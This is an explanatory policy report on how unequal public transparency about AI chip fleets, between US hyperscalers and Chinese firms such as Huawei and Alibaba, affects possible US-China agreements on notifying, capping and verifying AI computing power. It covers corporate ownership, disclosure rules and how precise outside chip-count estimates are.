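# Unequal transparency between US hyperscalers and China's state-linked chip programs, and what it means for AI agreements

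## What is the transparency imbalance, and which agreements would it affect?

The transparency imbalance is the difference between what outsiders can learn about the AI chips that large US companies hold and what they can learn about the chips that Chinese companies make and hold. It would affect agreements in which the United States and China limit the computing power used for AI, or report it to each other. Training the most advanced AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. These chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, and they use a lot of electricity. Proposals to limit AI therefore often start by counting them, which helps only if each government can believe the other's count.

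The US companies are hyperscalers, which run very large data centers for their own services and for cloud customers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all buy Nvidia chips in bulk and also design their own, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. All four are publicly traded and file quarterly accounts. The two main Chinese cases are Huawei, a telecommunications company whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's inside China, and Alibaba, whose T-Head unit designs chips for Alibaba's own cloud. Huawei has no listed shares. Alibaba trades in New York and Hong Kong and is itself a hyperscaler, so it fits badly into any scheme that sorts companies by country. People often call both programs "state-linked", a label that is unclear unless one specifies whether the state owns, funds, directs or buys from them.

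### Terms

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. It contains one or more dies, which are individual pieces of processed silicon. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two, so a million dies make at most half a million of those chips, and an analyst who confuses dies with chips will be off by a factor of two even without any secrecy. Chips also differ in computing power, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount.

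A company's fleet is all the AI chips it owns or controls, wherever they are, but control is hard to define. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centers outside China, and the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the practice on November 16, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A count of the chips in China would miss those rented in third countries, and negotiators would have to decide whether such chips belong to the owner's fleet or the renter's.

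A declaration is a government's formal statement to another party of the chips or facilities under its jurisdiction. It is correct if everything it lists is true, and complete if it lists everything it should. Suppose a government declares ten data centers with a chip count for each, and inspectors visit all ten and find that every count matches. The declaration is correct, but if the government left out an eleventh data center, it is incomplete, and even careful inspection of the ten listed sites would not reveal the omission. Inspectors can check correctness if they have access to the declared sites, but checking completeness means searching the rest of the country, which depends on the country's general openness.

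Verification is how one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. States can do some of it without permission through national technical means, which are their own ways of monitoring another state, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Cooperative verification requires the inspected party's consent and includes inspections, shared records and installed monitoring devices. Managed access is an inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to the agreement, such as the design of a model running in the inspected room.

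Reciprocity can mean that both parties accept the same obligations, or that they accept obligations of equal weight. Identical duties would not necessarily weigh the same on a country whose companies publish a lot and a country whose companies publish little. This difference is easy to miss because both governments endorse the word. In September, the White House described the US-China relationship as resting on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, attributes the same three nouns to Xi Jinping in November, when he was discussing cooperation on drugs, migration and fraud.

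### The argument from imbalance

The case that unequal transparency rules out a deal runs as follows.

1. Outsiders can estimate US fleets from public records.
2. Outsiders cannot do the same for Chinese fleets.
3. An agreement on AI computing would therefore bind the United States more tightly than China.
4. No US government would accept such an agreement.

If all four claims are true, a reciprocal agreement has to wait until China becomes more open. But they are different kinds of claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

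The claim about US fleets is less certain than it looks, because company accounts report dollars spent, not numbers of chips. To estimate chip counts from spending, an analyst must assume a price per chip and the share of spending that goes to buildings, power and networking. Chips that Google or Amazon designs for its own use may have no sale price. Comparing independent estimates with one another, and with the few chip counts that companies have released, would test the claim.

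Assessing transparency about Chinese fleets requires knowing how large the error is in public estimates of Huawei's and Alibaba's chips, and how much the US government knows that the public does not. A treaty partner can have evidence beyond public records. For example, Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H200 chip to China, so Washington has a record of each licensed sale. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on November 20 that he saw "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while Chinese companies try to build their own chips, The Straits Times reports. A chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes leaves no such record, so the more China replaces Nvidia's chips with its own, the less Washington can learn from its export files.

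The argument depends mostly on the "therefore" in the third premise. If, hypothetically, both countries accepted a cap of one million H100-equivalents, and each could estimate the other's total with an error of 5% for the US fleet and 40% for the Chinese one, the United States could exceed the cap by about 50,000 before China could be confident of a breach. China could exceed it by about 400,000 before the United States could be confident, so the same cap would be looser for China in practice. But those error figures assume no agreed inspections. An agreement with its own inspections could shrink the larger error, and how tightly the cap bound each side would then depend on the quality of the inspections rather than on what companies had published. Even so, journalists, courts or employees might expose a US breach where no inspector was looking, and inspections in China would not fully make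 up for that. The relevant evidence is the record of earlier inspection arrangements between open and closed states, and whether a government can show that its list of chips is complete.

The fourth premise is a prediction about politics. US officials have certainly voiced reluctance, but the reason they give is a different one. In May, Bessent said he did not think there would be any AI talks if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported the June remark that gives the article its headline. In September Trump told reporters that China wanted to halt US progress because the United States was far ahead, as Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* recounts in Arabic. All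 three remarks are about keeping a lead. A government that holds this view would resist a cap even if it could see every chip in China, so the imbalance may be doing less work in US policy than the argument supposes. (Chinese officials have objections of their own to a slowdown.)

### Four kinds of agreement

The transparency imbalance would matter more for some agreements between the two governments than for others. The four kinds under discussion differ in how much each side must know about the other's chip fleet.

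An incident notification agreement requires almost no transparency about chips. Each government promises to tell the other when something goes badly wrong with an AI system, such as an autonomous attack that crosses a border. The parties need a definition of an incident, a contact who answers, and some reason to think the other side will use the channel. A government can conceal an incident, but knowing how many Ascend chips Huawei has shipped would hardly help anyone detect that.

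Notice of large training runs asks for more. Under such an agreement a government would tell the other side when one of its companies starts to train a model above some threshold of total computation. The computation in a run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the fraction of that speed the company achieves in practice, times the duration. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. With a threshold of 10^26 operations and 40% of peak speed, a company would cross the line in 90 days with about 32,000 H100s:

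10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000

The other party therefore needs to know about the large clusters but can ignore a university with 500 chips. This test is weaker against a company willing to wait a full year, which needs only about 8,000 chips, or one that can split a run across several sites, which needs no single large cluster. Still, the other party doesn't need a count of the whole fleet, and a missed notice does limited harm because the run itself was permitted.

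A cap on training forbids the run, which increases both the motive to hide it and the harm from missing it. Knowing where the large clusters are is no longer enough, because it can be hard to tell from outside whether a data center is training a new model or serving an old one to customers, which the cap would allow. The parties need to know what declared chips are doing and have some confidence that no undeclared cluster is big enough to do the forbidden run. They can tolerate small errors in the total chip count, but not a missing cluster of 30,000 chips.

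The imbalance would most affect a cap on total chips. Every chip counts towards the cap, including those at small sites, in storage, or rented abroad, so declarations would have to be more complete than any of the other agreements would require. The parties would also need a common unit, and the totals would depend on which one they chose. Two types of chip with equal peak speed may differ in memory and in how well they work together in large numbers, and each government would favour the conversion that makes its own total smaller.

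Whether the transparency imbalance is a reason against an AI deal with China therefore depends on the deal. It is no objection to an agreement on incident notification, some objection to agreements on notice or on training caps, and a substantial objection to one on chip caps.

### Where US-China talks stand in December 2026

The talks so far concern the least demanding kind of agreement. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The main result came from the Washington summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted by The Korea Times, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The US text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council's version, which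 ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, keeps "AI" and otherwise matches it closely.

Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. US negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026).

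Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, and he spoke of a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. Exchanging testing practices is useful, but neither side would learn how many chips the other has.

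Six days later the Commerce Department issued its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, Global Times reports, and the dispute overshadowed the November 19 meeting in Shenzhen, where Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese side did report a promise of more cooperation on AI and an intention to draw up an "action plan" for the whole relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

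Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. It also reports that Trump, speaking at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

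Then on November 20, back in Washington, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This can be reconciled with the Shenzhen remarks, since a bilateral arrangement isn't a global one. But a cap on training or chips would be hard to describe as anything but a control.

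None of the announced measures provides for verifying compute. The two governments have published no duty to declare chips, no threshold for reporting a training run, and no right to inspect a data center or install a monitor in one. The joint guardrails could include any of these, but as of early December they have only been mentioned in a press briefing, without details. Trump and Xi may take them further at the G20 summit in Miami, where Ng expects them to meet next (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The summit is due on December 14 and 15, and the US hosts are trying to shorten the G20's agenda, according to bdnews24's *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reports, so any progress in Miami is more likely to come from the two leaders' own meeting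 than from the group.

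## How closely are the chip programs on each side tied to the state?

Any chip count that the two governments exchange would have to start from companies' own records, so it matters what kind of companies keep them. Companies differ in whether outside investors can buy their shares, whether a government owns, funds, directs or buys from them, and whether they publish how many AI chips they make or hold. These three properties are separate, but the usual contrast between listed US firms and Chinese state programs treats them as one. A listed company can be partly state-owned and a private one can publish audited accounts, but an outsider would learn little about either company's chips from those facts.

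### Who owns Huawei

Huawei has never sold shares on a stock exchange. According to Huawei's *Annual Report 2024*, its parent company has two shareholders, the founder Ren Zhengfei and a trade union. Huawei's *Corporate Fact Sheet* puts Ren's stake at nearly 0.59% at the end of 2025. The union holds the rest for an employee shareholding scheme with 169,054 members, some of them retired. Huawei therefore calls itself a private company wholly owned by its employees.

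Employees with voting rights in the scheme elect a Representatives' Commission of up to 161 people, with one vote per share. Huawei reports that 127,909 employees voted in February 2025. The Commission exercises the union's rights as a shareholder and elects the board, with one vote per member. On paper, the staff control the board through the Commission, with no public official involved. But all 17 directors named in the 2024 report also sit on the Commission that elects the board.

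In *Who Owns Huawei?*, the American academics Balding and Clarke (2019) rejected the company's account. They argued that the employees' "shares" are at most contractual claims in a profit-sharing plan, because members of a Chinese trade union have no right to the assets the union holds. They were confident that the employees do not own or control Huawei. Their better-known conclusion, that Huawei may be "effectively state-owned", holds only if the union's stake is genuine and the union works the way Chinese unions generally do. Chinese unions belong to a national federation under Communist Party leadership, so Huawei's union would then answer to the Party.

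Huawei denied state ownership and repeated that its employees control it through virtual shares, according to The New Economy's *Huawei denies claims it is owned by the Chinese Government*. There is also an innocent explanation for why a union holds the shares. Chinese law allows a limited liability company at most 50 shareholders, so Huawei could not have registered its staff individually, and a union was one of the few alternatives. This does not settle who owns the shares. Pekingnology's *Who Really Owns Huawei?*, which presents a response to the two academics, treats the central question as whether they belong to the employees or count as "trade union assets".

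Balding and Clarke's case against employee ownership is stronger than their case for state ownership. Holders of virtual shares can't sell them on a market and have only contractual rights, which fall well short of ownership. But the case for state ownership assumes that Huawei's union works like unions in general, and Huawei's published election rules, if accurate, describe one that doesn't. Outsiders can't check whether the company follows these rules. The most likely reading is that senior managers run the company and that Ren has much more influence than his stake implies (accounts of the company's rules give him a veto over some board decisions). Ren's service in the army's engineering corps until 1983 and his attendance at a Party congress in 1982, which critics often raise, are weak evidence about who directs the company today because they date back over forty years.

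### What Huawei's accounts contain

Huawei publishes far more than an unlisted company has to. KPMG has audited it since 2000 and gave a clean opinion on the 2024 accounts. Huawei publishes a summary of those accounts, which the auditors warn lacks some disclosures required by international accounting standards and is no substitute for the full version. The summary still runs to about 40 pages, with notes on inventories, leases, legal cases and debt.

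Huawei's reported revenue is nearly useless for counting chips because it is divided into five businesses, with no separate entry for the Ascend line. Computing equipment falls under "ICT infrastructure", together with mobile network gear, optical equipment and data storage. Revenue from that business rose 2.6% to CNY 375 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce, which cites CNBC. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* (2026) puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion before a projected rise to $12 billion in 2026. At the exchange rate in TrendForce's article, $7.5 billion is about CNY 52 billion, or 14% of ICT infrastructure revenue if all of it belongs there. Ascend sales could have risen by CNY 20 billion in 2025 while network gear sales fell by CNY 10 billion, and outsiders would still have seen growth of about 2.6%.

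The inventory note has a similar problem. The value of half-finished goods rose 60% during 2024, from CNY 34.5 billion to CNY 55.2 billion. Huawei was stockpiling silicon wafers and memory for AI chips in this period, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, and this may have contributed to the increase. But phone parts could account for much of it, since Huawei also makes phones and reports that its revenue from consumer products grew by almost CNY 94 billion that year. The same annual report gives no chip count, but it does give the number of car components shipped in 2024, more than 23 million sets, so the omission isn't due to a general reluctance to publish volumes.

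Huawei also borrows from the public. In early 2025 it issued CNY 8 billion of commercial paper, a form of short-term tradable debt. Companies that sell debt in China's interbank market publish offering documents and regular accounts, so Huawei has some of the disclosure duties of a listed company. But lenders want to know whether they will be repaid, and Huawei can reassure them with its CNY 372 billion in cash and short-term investments, without disclosing how many chips it shipped.

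### State money and SMIC

Huawei's accounts show government grants of CNY 5.7 billion recorded as income in 2024 and CNY 7.3 billion in 2023, mostly tied to research projects. The 2024 grants equal about 3% of the company's research spending. If Huawei received no other state support, it would be hard to call it a state-funded program.

The grants are best treated as a minimum estimate of state support, because they leave out cheap credit, purchases by state-owned customers such as China's mobile carriers, and money that reaches Huawei's suppliers, which could be the largest of the three. China's national semiconductor fund, the Big Fund, raised about $47.5 billion for its third phase in May 2024, and WireScreen describes it as the financing engine behind Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC. WireScreen sells ownership data to firms worried about hidden state links, so it has a commercial reason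 to emphasise them, but the fund's existence and rough size are not in dispute.

SMIC matters because Huawei designs its chips but does not manufacture most of them. Many of the dies in the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, despite US export rules. The Ascend 950 that followed depends much more on SMIC, according to Epoch AI, which thinks this is why Huawei made the dies smaller. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C had two of about 665. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and Huawei would have had to throw away too many of them on SMIC's less mature process.

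SMIC is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and state-backed investors are among its largest shareholders. It publishes how many wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into dies) it ships each quarter, but not how many go to Huawei. Its advanced capacity is scarce, so whoever allocates it among customers has considerable influence over the Ascend program. This link to the state seems to me more important than the one through the trade union, because it would exist even if Huawei's employees owned all of the company's shares outright.

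### Alibaba and T-Head

Alibaba is a public company whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. It files full audited accounts each year on Form 20-F, the annual report that the US securities regulator requires of foreign companies. Its investors have less control than they would in a typical US company. They own shares in a Cayman Islands company that controls parts of the Chinese business through contracts instead of shares, and a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of the board. Huawei's staff and Alibaba's shareholders both depend on contracts more than most owners of US shares do, although Alibaba's investors can sell whenever they like.

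Alibaba's accounts include the costs and sales of its chip unit, T-Head, in the group's much larger totals and don't report them separately. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Alibaba was preparing to list T-Head separately, which would bring a prospectus showing the unit's revenue, main customers and suppliers. That would help outsiders estimate how many chips T-Head makes, but it would be less useful for estimating Alibaba's total computing capacity, which also includes chips bought from Nvidia and capacity rented abroad.

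The US government considers Alibaba a military company. In 2021 Congress told the Pentagon to list Chinese firms that the Chinese military controls or that contribute to China's defense industry. The Pentagon added Alibaba on June 8, 2026, on two grounds. AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asserts Alibaba is affiliated with the commission that manages the Chinese government's shares in state companies, and that it contributes to the defense industry through an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

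Alibaba sued in a federal court in California later that month. It said it has an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with the shareholding commission. It also argued that "a regulator is not an affiliate", since every company operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry's rules. Alibaba complained about the procedure too. The Pentagon had posted a version of the list in February and withdrawn it within minutes, and Alibaba says it then submitted evidence to which the department never replied, according to Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s blacklist*.

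AFP's *Alibaba Sues Pentagon Over Blacklist Designation* (2026) also reports a weaker argument from Alibaba, that major US financial institutions, including JPMorgan, Citigroup and BlackRock, dominate its shareholder base. Banks and fund managers often hold shares for clients, and Citigroup's bank is the depositary for Alibaba's American shares, so Citigroup's name on the register is little evidence of who has an interest in the company. More importantly, a government can direct a company on its own territory even if the shareholders are foreign.

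The Pentagon's two published grounds are thin too. They concern affiliation and don't describe anything specific Alibaba did for the Chinese military. It is hard to predict from earlier lawsuits how the case will go, since Xiaomi and the toolmaker AMEC both got off the list after suing, while a judge ruled against the drone maker DJI in 2025. Even a win for the Pentagon would establish only that Alibaba meets a broad statutory definition, not how many of its chips are used for military work or whether it would misreport its chip fleet if Beijing asked it to.

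The chip market offers better evidence of state direction. WireScreen reports that in September 2025 Chinese regulators told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips that the US government had approved for sale. Large cloud companies like Alibaba were the natural customers for those chips. Through such orders, the government can change what a company buys without owning any of it.

### Listed Chinese chip designers

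Several of Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors are listed companies with state investors. Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs chips for training and running AI models, trades on Shanghai's STAR Market. According to WireScreen, its founder Chen Tianshi owns 28.9% and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, owns 15.6%. Governments own about 23% of Hygon, which makes processors and AI accelerators. Moore Threads was founded by a former Nvidia executive, and its backers include the private technology groups ByteDance and Tencent and a fund of the state-owned carrier China Mobile.

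Analysts can quote these percentages because listed companies have to name their largest shareholders. Cambricon's listing makes the state's stake visible without removing it, so the company is more transparent than Huawei and also has more clearly documented state ownership.

Chinese filings can also be more useful than American ones for counting chips. Under China's annual report rules, listed companies that mainly sell goods must report how much of their main products they made, sold and kept in stock. US rules have no such general requirement, and Nvidia reports its sales in dollars. The Chinese figures are still a rough guide, because one product line can include chips of very different power, and companies can seek exemptions for commercial secrets. The figures also don't show where the chips went. But if Huawei listed its chip business in Shanghai under the same rules, outsiders would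 probably learn more about Ascend production than they know about some American chips.

### The same tests on the US side

US chip companies have become more closely tied to their government since 2025. In August 2025, the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel by converting federal support into shares. Intel sells few AI chips, so the stake matters little for counting them, but as a share of the company it isn't far below the Chinese Academy of Sciences' holding in Cambricon. That same month, the government began taking a cut of Nvidia's sales to China. WireScreen puts the cut at 15% of sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and at 25% for the more powerful H200 class in 2026. Critics dispute the government's authority to charge it. While the arrangement lasts, the government earns money from the Nvidia exports it approves.

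The hyperscalers are connected to the state mainly as suppliers. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, covering work from unclassified to top secret. Amazon and Microsoft run separate data centers for classified customers. Meta doesn't sell cloud services in this way, though it has opened its Llama models to US defense agencies. If Beijing listed American companies that contribute to the US defense industry, using the same wording as Congress, it could include Amazon, Google and Microsoft based on their public contracts, without having to argue about whether a regulator is an affiliate.

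Military work also limits what a listed company can publish. A US cloud company can report the total cost of its servers without revealing how many are in classified facilities. Chinese negotiators who hear that any investor can inspect American companies' servers could reasonably ask about the classified ones.

The Chinese government can still push its companies further than the US government can. American firms take their own government to court and sometimes win, and Washington's controls on Nvidia work mainly through published rules and licences. Alibaba had the chance to challenge the Pentagon in a US court, but it would have little prospect of winning a comparable case against the Chinese military in Beijing. It is therefore fair to call Alibaba and Huawei "state-linked" in the sense that the state can direct them, though not in the sense that it owns them. A government with strong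 control over its companies may also find it easier to collect their chip numbers, whether or not it shares them with anyone else.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, among the most important US developers, built large AI models as private companies, and in those years they published no annual accounts comparable to Huawei's audited summary. Outsiders could learn something about their computing power from the accounts of their listed suppliers, such as Microsoft for OpenAI and Amazon for Anthropic, but those accounts don't separate one customer's chips from the rest. The Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and in July it gave Anthropic, xAI and Google contracts with the same ceiling.

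US AI companies sometimes announce chip counts that securities rules don't require them to disclose. xAI announced in 2024 that its Memphis data center held 100,000 Nvidia chips. In January of that year, Mark Zuckerberg said in a social media post that Meta would have 350,000 H100s by December. No auditor checked either figure. Both companies had reason to impress engineers and investors with the size of their clusters, but an agreement that capped chips would give them reason to understate it.

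### Company by company

In the table, "no regular count" means the company does not routinely publish the total number of AI chips it makes or holds, though it may have announced figures for a single product or site.

| Company | Listing status | Audited accounts | Documented state ties | Chip numbers published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Unlisted; sells debt to the public | Yes, published as a summary | Research grants; reliance on state-backed SMIC; disputed role of the trade union | No regular count |
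| Alibaba, including T-Head | New York and Hong Kong | Yes, for the whole group | Subject to state direction; Pentagon alleges affiliation with two state bodies, which Alibaba denies | No regular count |
| SMIC | Hong Kong and Shanghai | Yes | State-backed shareholders | Wafers shipped, with no figure for Huawei |
| Cambricon | Shanghai | Yes | Chinese Academy of Sciences owns 15.6% | Chinese rules call for quantities by main product |
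| Nvidia | United States | Yes | Government takes a cut of some sales to China | No regular count |
| Intel | United States | Yes | Government agreed in 2025 to take about 10% | No regular count |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft | United States | Yes | Pentagon cloud contract, including classified work | No regular count |
| Meta | United States | Yes | Llama models available to defense agencies | No regular count; one fleet target announced in 2024 |
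| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Private when they built their first large models | None published in that period | Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each in 2025 | No regular count; xAI announced a figure for one site |

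## How accurately can outsiders count each side's chips?

None of the large companies on either side regularly publishes a count of its AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate. A simple way to compare the precision of their estimates is to divide the width of each estimate's range by its central value, with a lower percentage meaning a more precise estimate. For example, if an analyst puts a fleet at 1 million H100-equivalents and is 90% confident that the true number is between 800,000 and 1.3 million, the range is 500,000 wide, or 50% of the central value.

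Many of the published ranges come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and a companion database of chip sales. Epoch AI produces them by simulation, drawing a random value for each uncertain input, such as a price, calculating the chip count, and repeating this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI reports that for most of its chip sales ranges, the top is about twice the bottom.

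An estimate's range shows only how uncertain the analyst is. Checking the estimate's accuracy requires a true number, and American companies have released a few.

### Nvidia's sales and Nvidia's customers

Nvidia gives outsiders the most to work with. It reports its revenue from data center computing hardware every quarter, and in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 this came to $102.3 billion. Epoch AI takes off a few percent for software and cloud services, uses Nvidia's comments to investors to divide the rest among chip models, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price:

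chips sold = computing revenue × the model's share ÷ price per chip

Chip prices are uncertain because Nvidia doesn't publish them. For H100s and H200s sold in 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip. At those prices, $10 billion of revenue would mean about 310,000 to 400,000 chips.

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave shipment totals that can be used to check outside estimates. He said Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and six million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. The Blackwell figure was a count of dies, and each chip has two, so the total was three million chips. Epoch AI's model had come close for a method that starts from dollar figures, with estimates of 4.3 million Hoppers (about 8% too high) and 2.54 million Blackwells (about 15% too low).

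But Nvidia's sales figures don't show who has the chips. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, but doesn't disclose each one's share. Epoch AI takes the split from financial analysts and checks it against the customers' capital spending. The check works adequately for Microsoft and Meta, which buy mostly from Nvidia, but even for them the evidence can conflict. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips in 2024, while Zuckerberg's target for that year implied about 340,000. Meta never confirmed that it met the target, and Omdia's figure may cover only part of the year.

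Oracle's chips are harder to count. Oracle became one of the largest buyers of Nvidia chips in 2025, but Epoch AI found only one firm's estimate of its 2024 purchases. Capital spending is less informative for Google and Amazon because both also build data centers for their own chips, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's own chip, Maia, out of its counts because there is so little public information about it.

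CoreWeave, a listed American company that rents out AI chips and does little else, shows how much disclosure can help. Before selling shares in 2025, it told the US securities regulator that it had 250,000 chips drawing 360 megawatts. It has since reported its megawatts every quarter, so Epoch AI can estimate how many chips it added by dividing each increase by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of the server. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is 852,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 811,000 to 866,000. That range spans 6% of the estimate, the narrowest for any large owner.

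### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a listed chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products, so Epoch AI uses Broadcom's accounts to estimate Google's spending. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives said that custom processors made up 65% to 70% of this. That is at least $8 billion, mostly from Google and Meta. Meta's share was about $987 million, which is public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Google therefore spent roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion.

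Epoch AI then estimates the price of each chip from the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the sale price as gross profit, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. For the newest TPU in the estimate, the v7, this method gives a median price of $12,000. One research firm thinks the price is $8,000, and at that price the same spending would buy 50% more chips. Epoch AI also has to judge how many of each TPU generation Google bought, and it relies heavily on conversations with experts to do so.

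Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's TPU fleet is equivalent to almost 4 million H100s. The range is 3.1 million to 4.5 million, a spread of about 36% of the central estimate. Google hasn't released a figure that outsiders could use to check the estimate.

Amazon's published count of its Trainium2 chips fell below the range that Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI had no revenue figure for Trainium2, so it started from two large data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. Satellite images and company statements suggested that these held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that this was around half of those in use, and put the total at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million. In February 2026, Amazon said that it had 1.4 million.

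The estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 1.8 times the true number, which lay well below the bottom of the estimated range. The weak step was the guess that half of the chips were elsewhere. The error was about 730,000 H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's conversion of 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total chip output in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI later reworked the same kind of evidence with wider assumptions and got 1.9 million chips, with a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The width of that range is 74% of the central value, and Amazon's figure falls near its lower end.

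### Huawei's Ascend chips

Epoch AI has no useful revenue figures or company disclosure for Huawei, so it collects estimates from analysts and the press, picks a central value for each chip, and converts to H100-equivalents using published specifications. This gives 180,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 (range 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 for 2025 (range 450,000 to 620,000). The widths of these ranges are 61% and 32% of the central estimates. The estimate of Huawei's 2025 output is therefore nominally slightly more precise than the estimate of Google's TPU fleet.

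The underlying estimates for 2025 are much further apart than that. The lowest came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department's head of export controls, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast 805,000. The investment research firm Bernstein and the news agency Bloomberg gave figures in between. The last column of the table assumes two dies for each 910C and one for each older 910B.

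| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | All chips | Dies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | No split | No split | 200,000 at most | 400,000 at most |
| Bloomberg | Not given | About 300,000 | Not given | About 600,000 for the 910C |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million |
| Epoch AI | About 200,000 | About 600,000 | About 800,000 | About 1.4 million |

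Some of the spread between estimates arises because some count chips and others count dies. SemiAnalysis's forecast is 805,000 chips, or 1.46 million dies. Bloomberg reported that for 2026 Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend range, including dies already in stock. These figures are compatible because each 910C uses two dies, so 600,000 of them need 1.2 million, leaving up to 400,000 for other Ascend chips.

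Stockpiles could explain most of the rest. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, which supplied it through 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have meant only chips made entirely in China. If so, the other 605,000 chips in the SemiAnalysis forecast would contain TSMC dies. Even if all of them were 910Cs, they would use about 1.2 million dies, well within the stockpile. Of the full gap between 200,000 and 1.46 million, about 650,000 would then come from counting dies instead of chips, and about 600,000 from chips with stockpiled foreign dies.

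That is the most charitable reading of the official figure, but Patel and colleagues don't accept it. They consider 200,000 far too low because SMIC could exceed it with a small share of its advanced capacity. The number of good dies SMIC makes is therefore still disputed.

The difference between production and shipments is harder to measure because nobody publishes both for Huawei. Figures from its smaller competitor Cambricon give some idea of how large the difference can be. Cambricon's annual report shows that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, so production was 9% higher than sales. The report's growth rates imply that it made about 25,000 in 2024 and sold about 39,000. The two measures can evidently differ by half or more in a single year, though they should converge over several years. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, and warns that this may be wrong.

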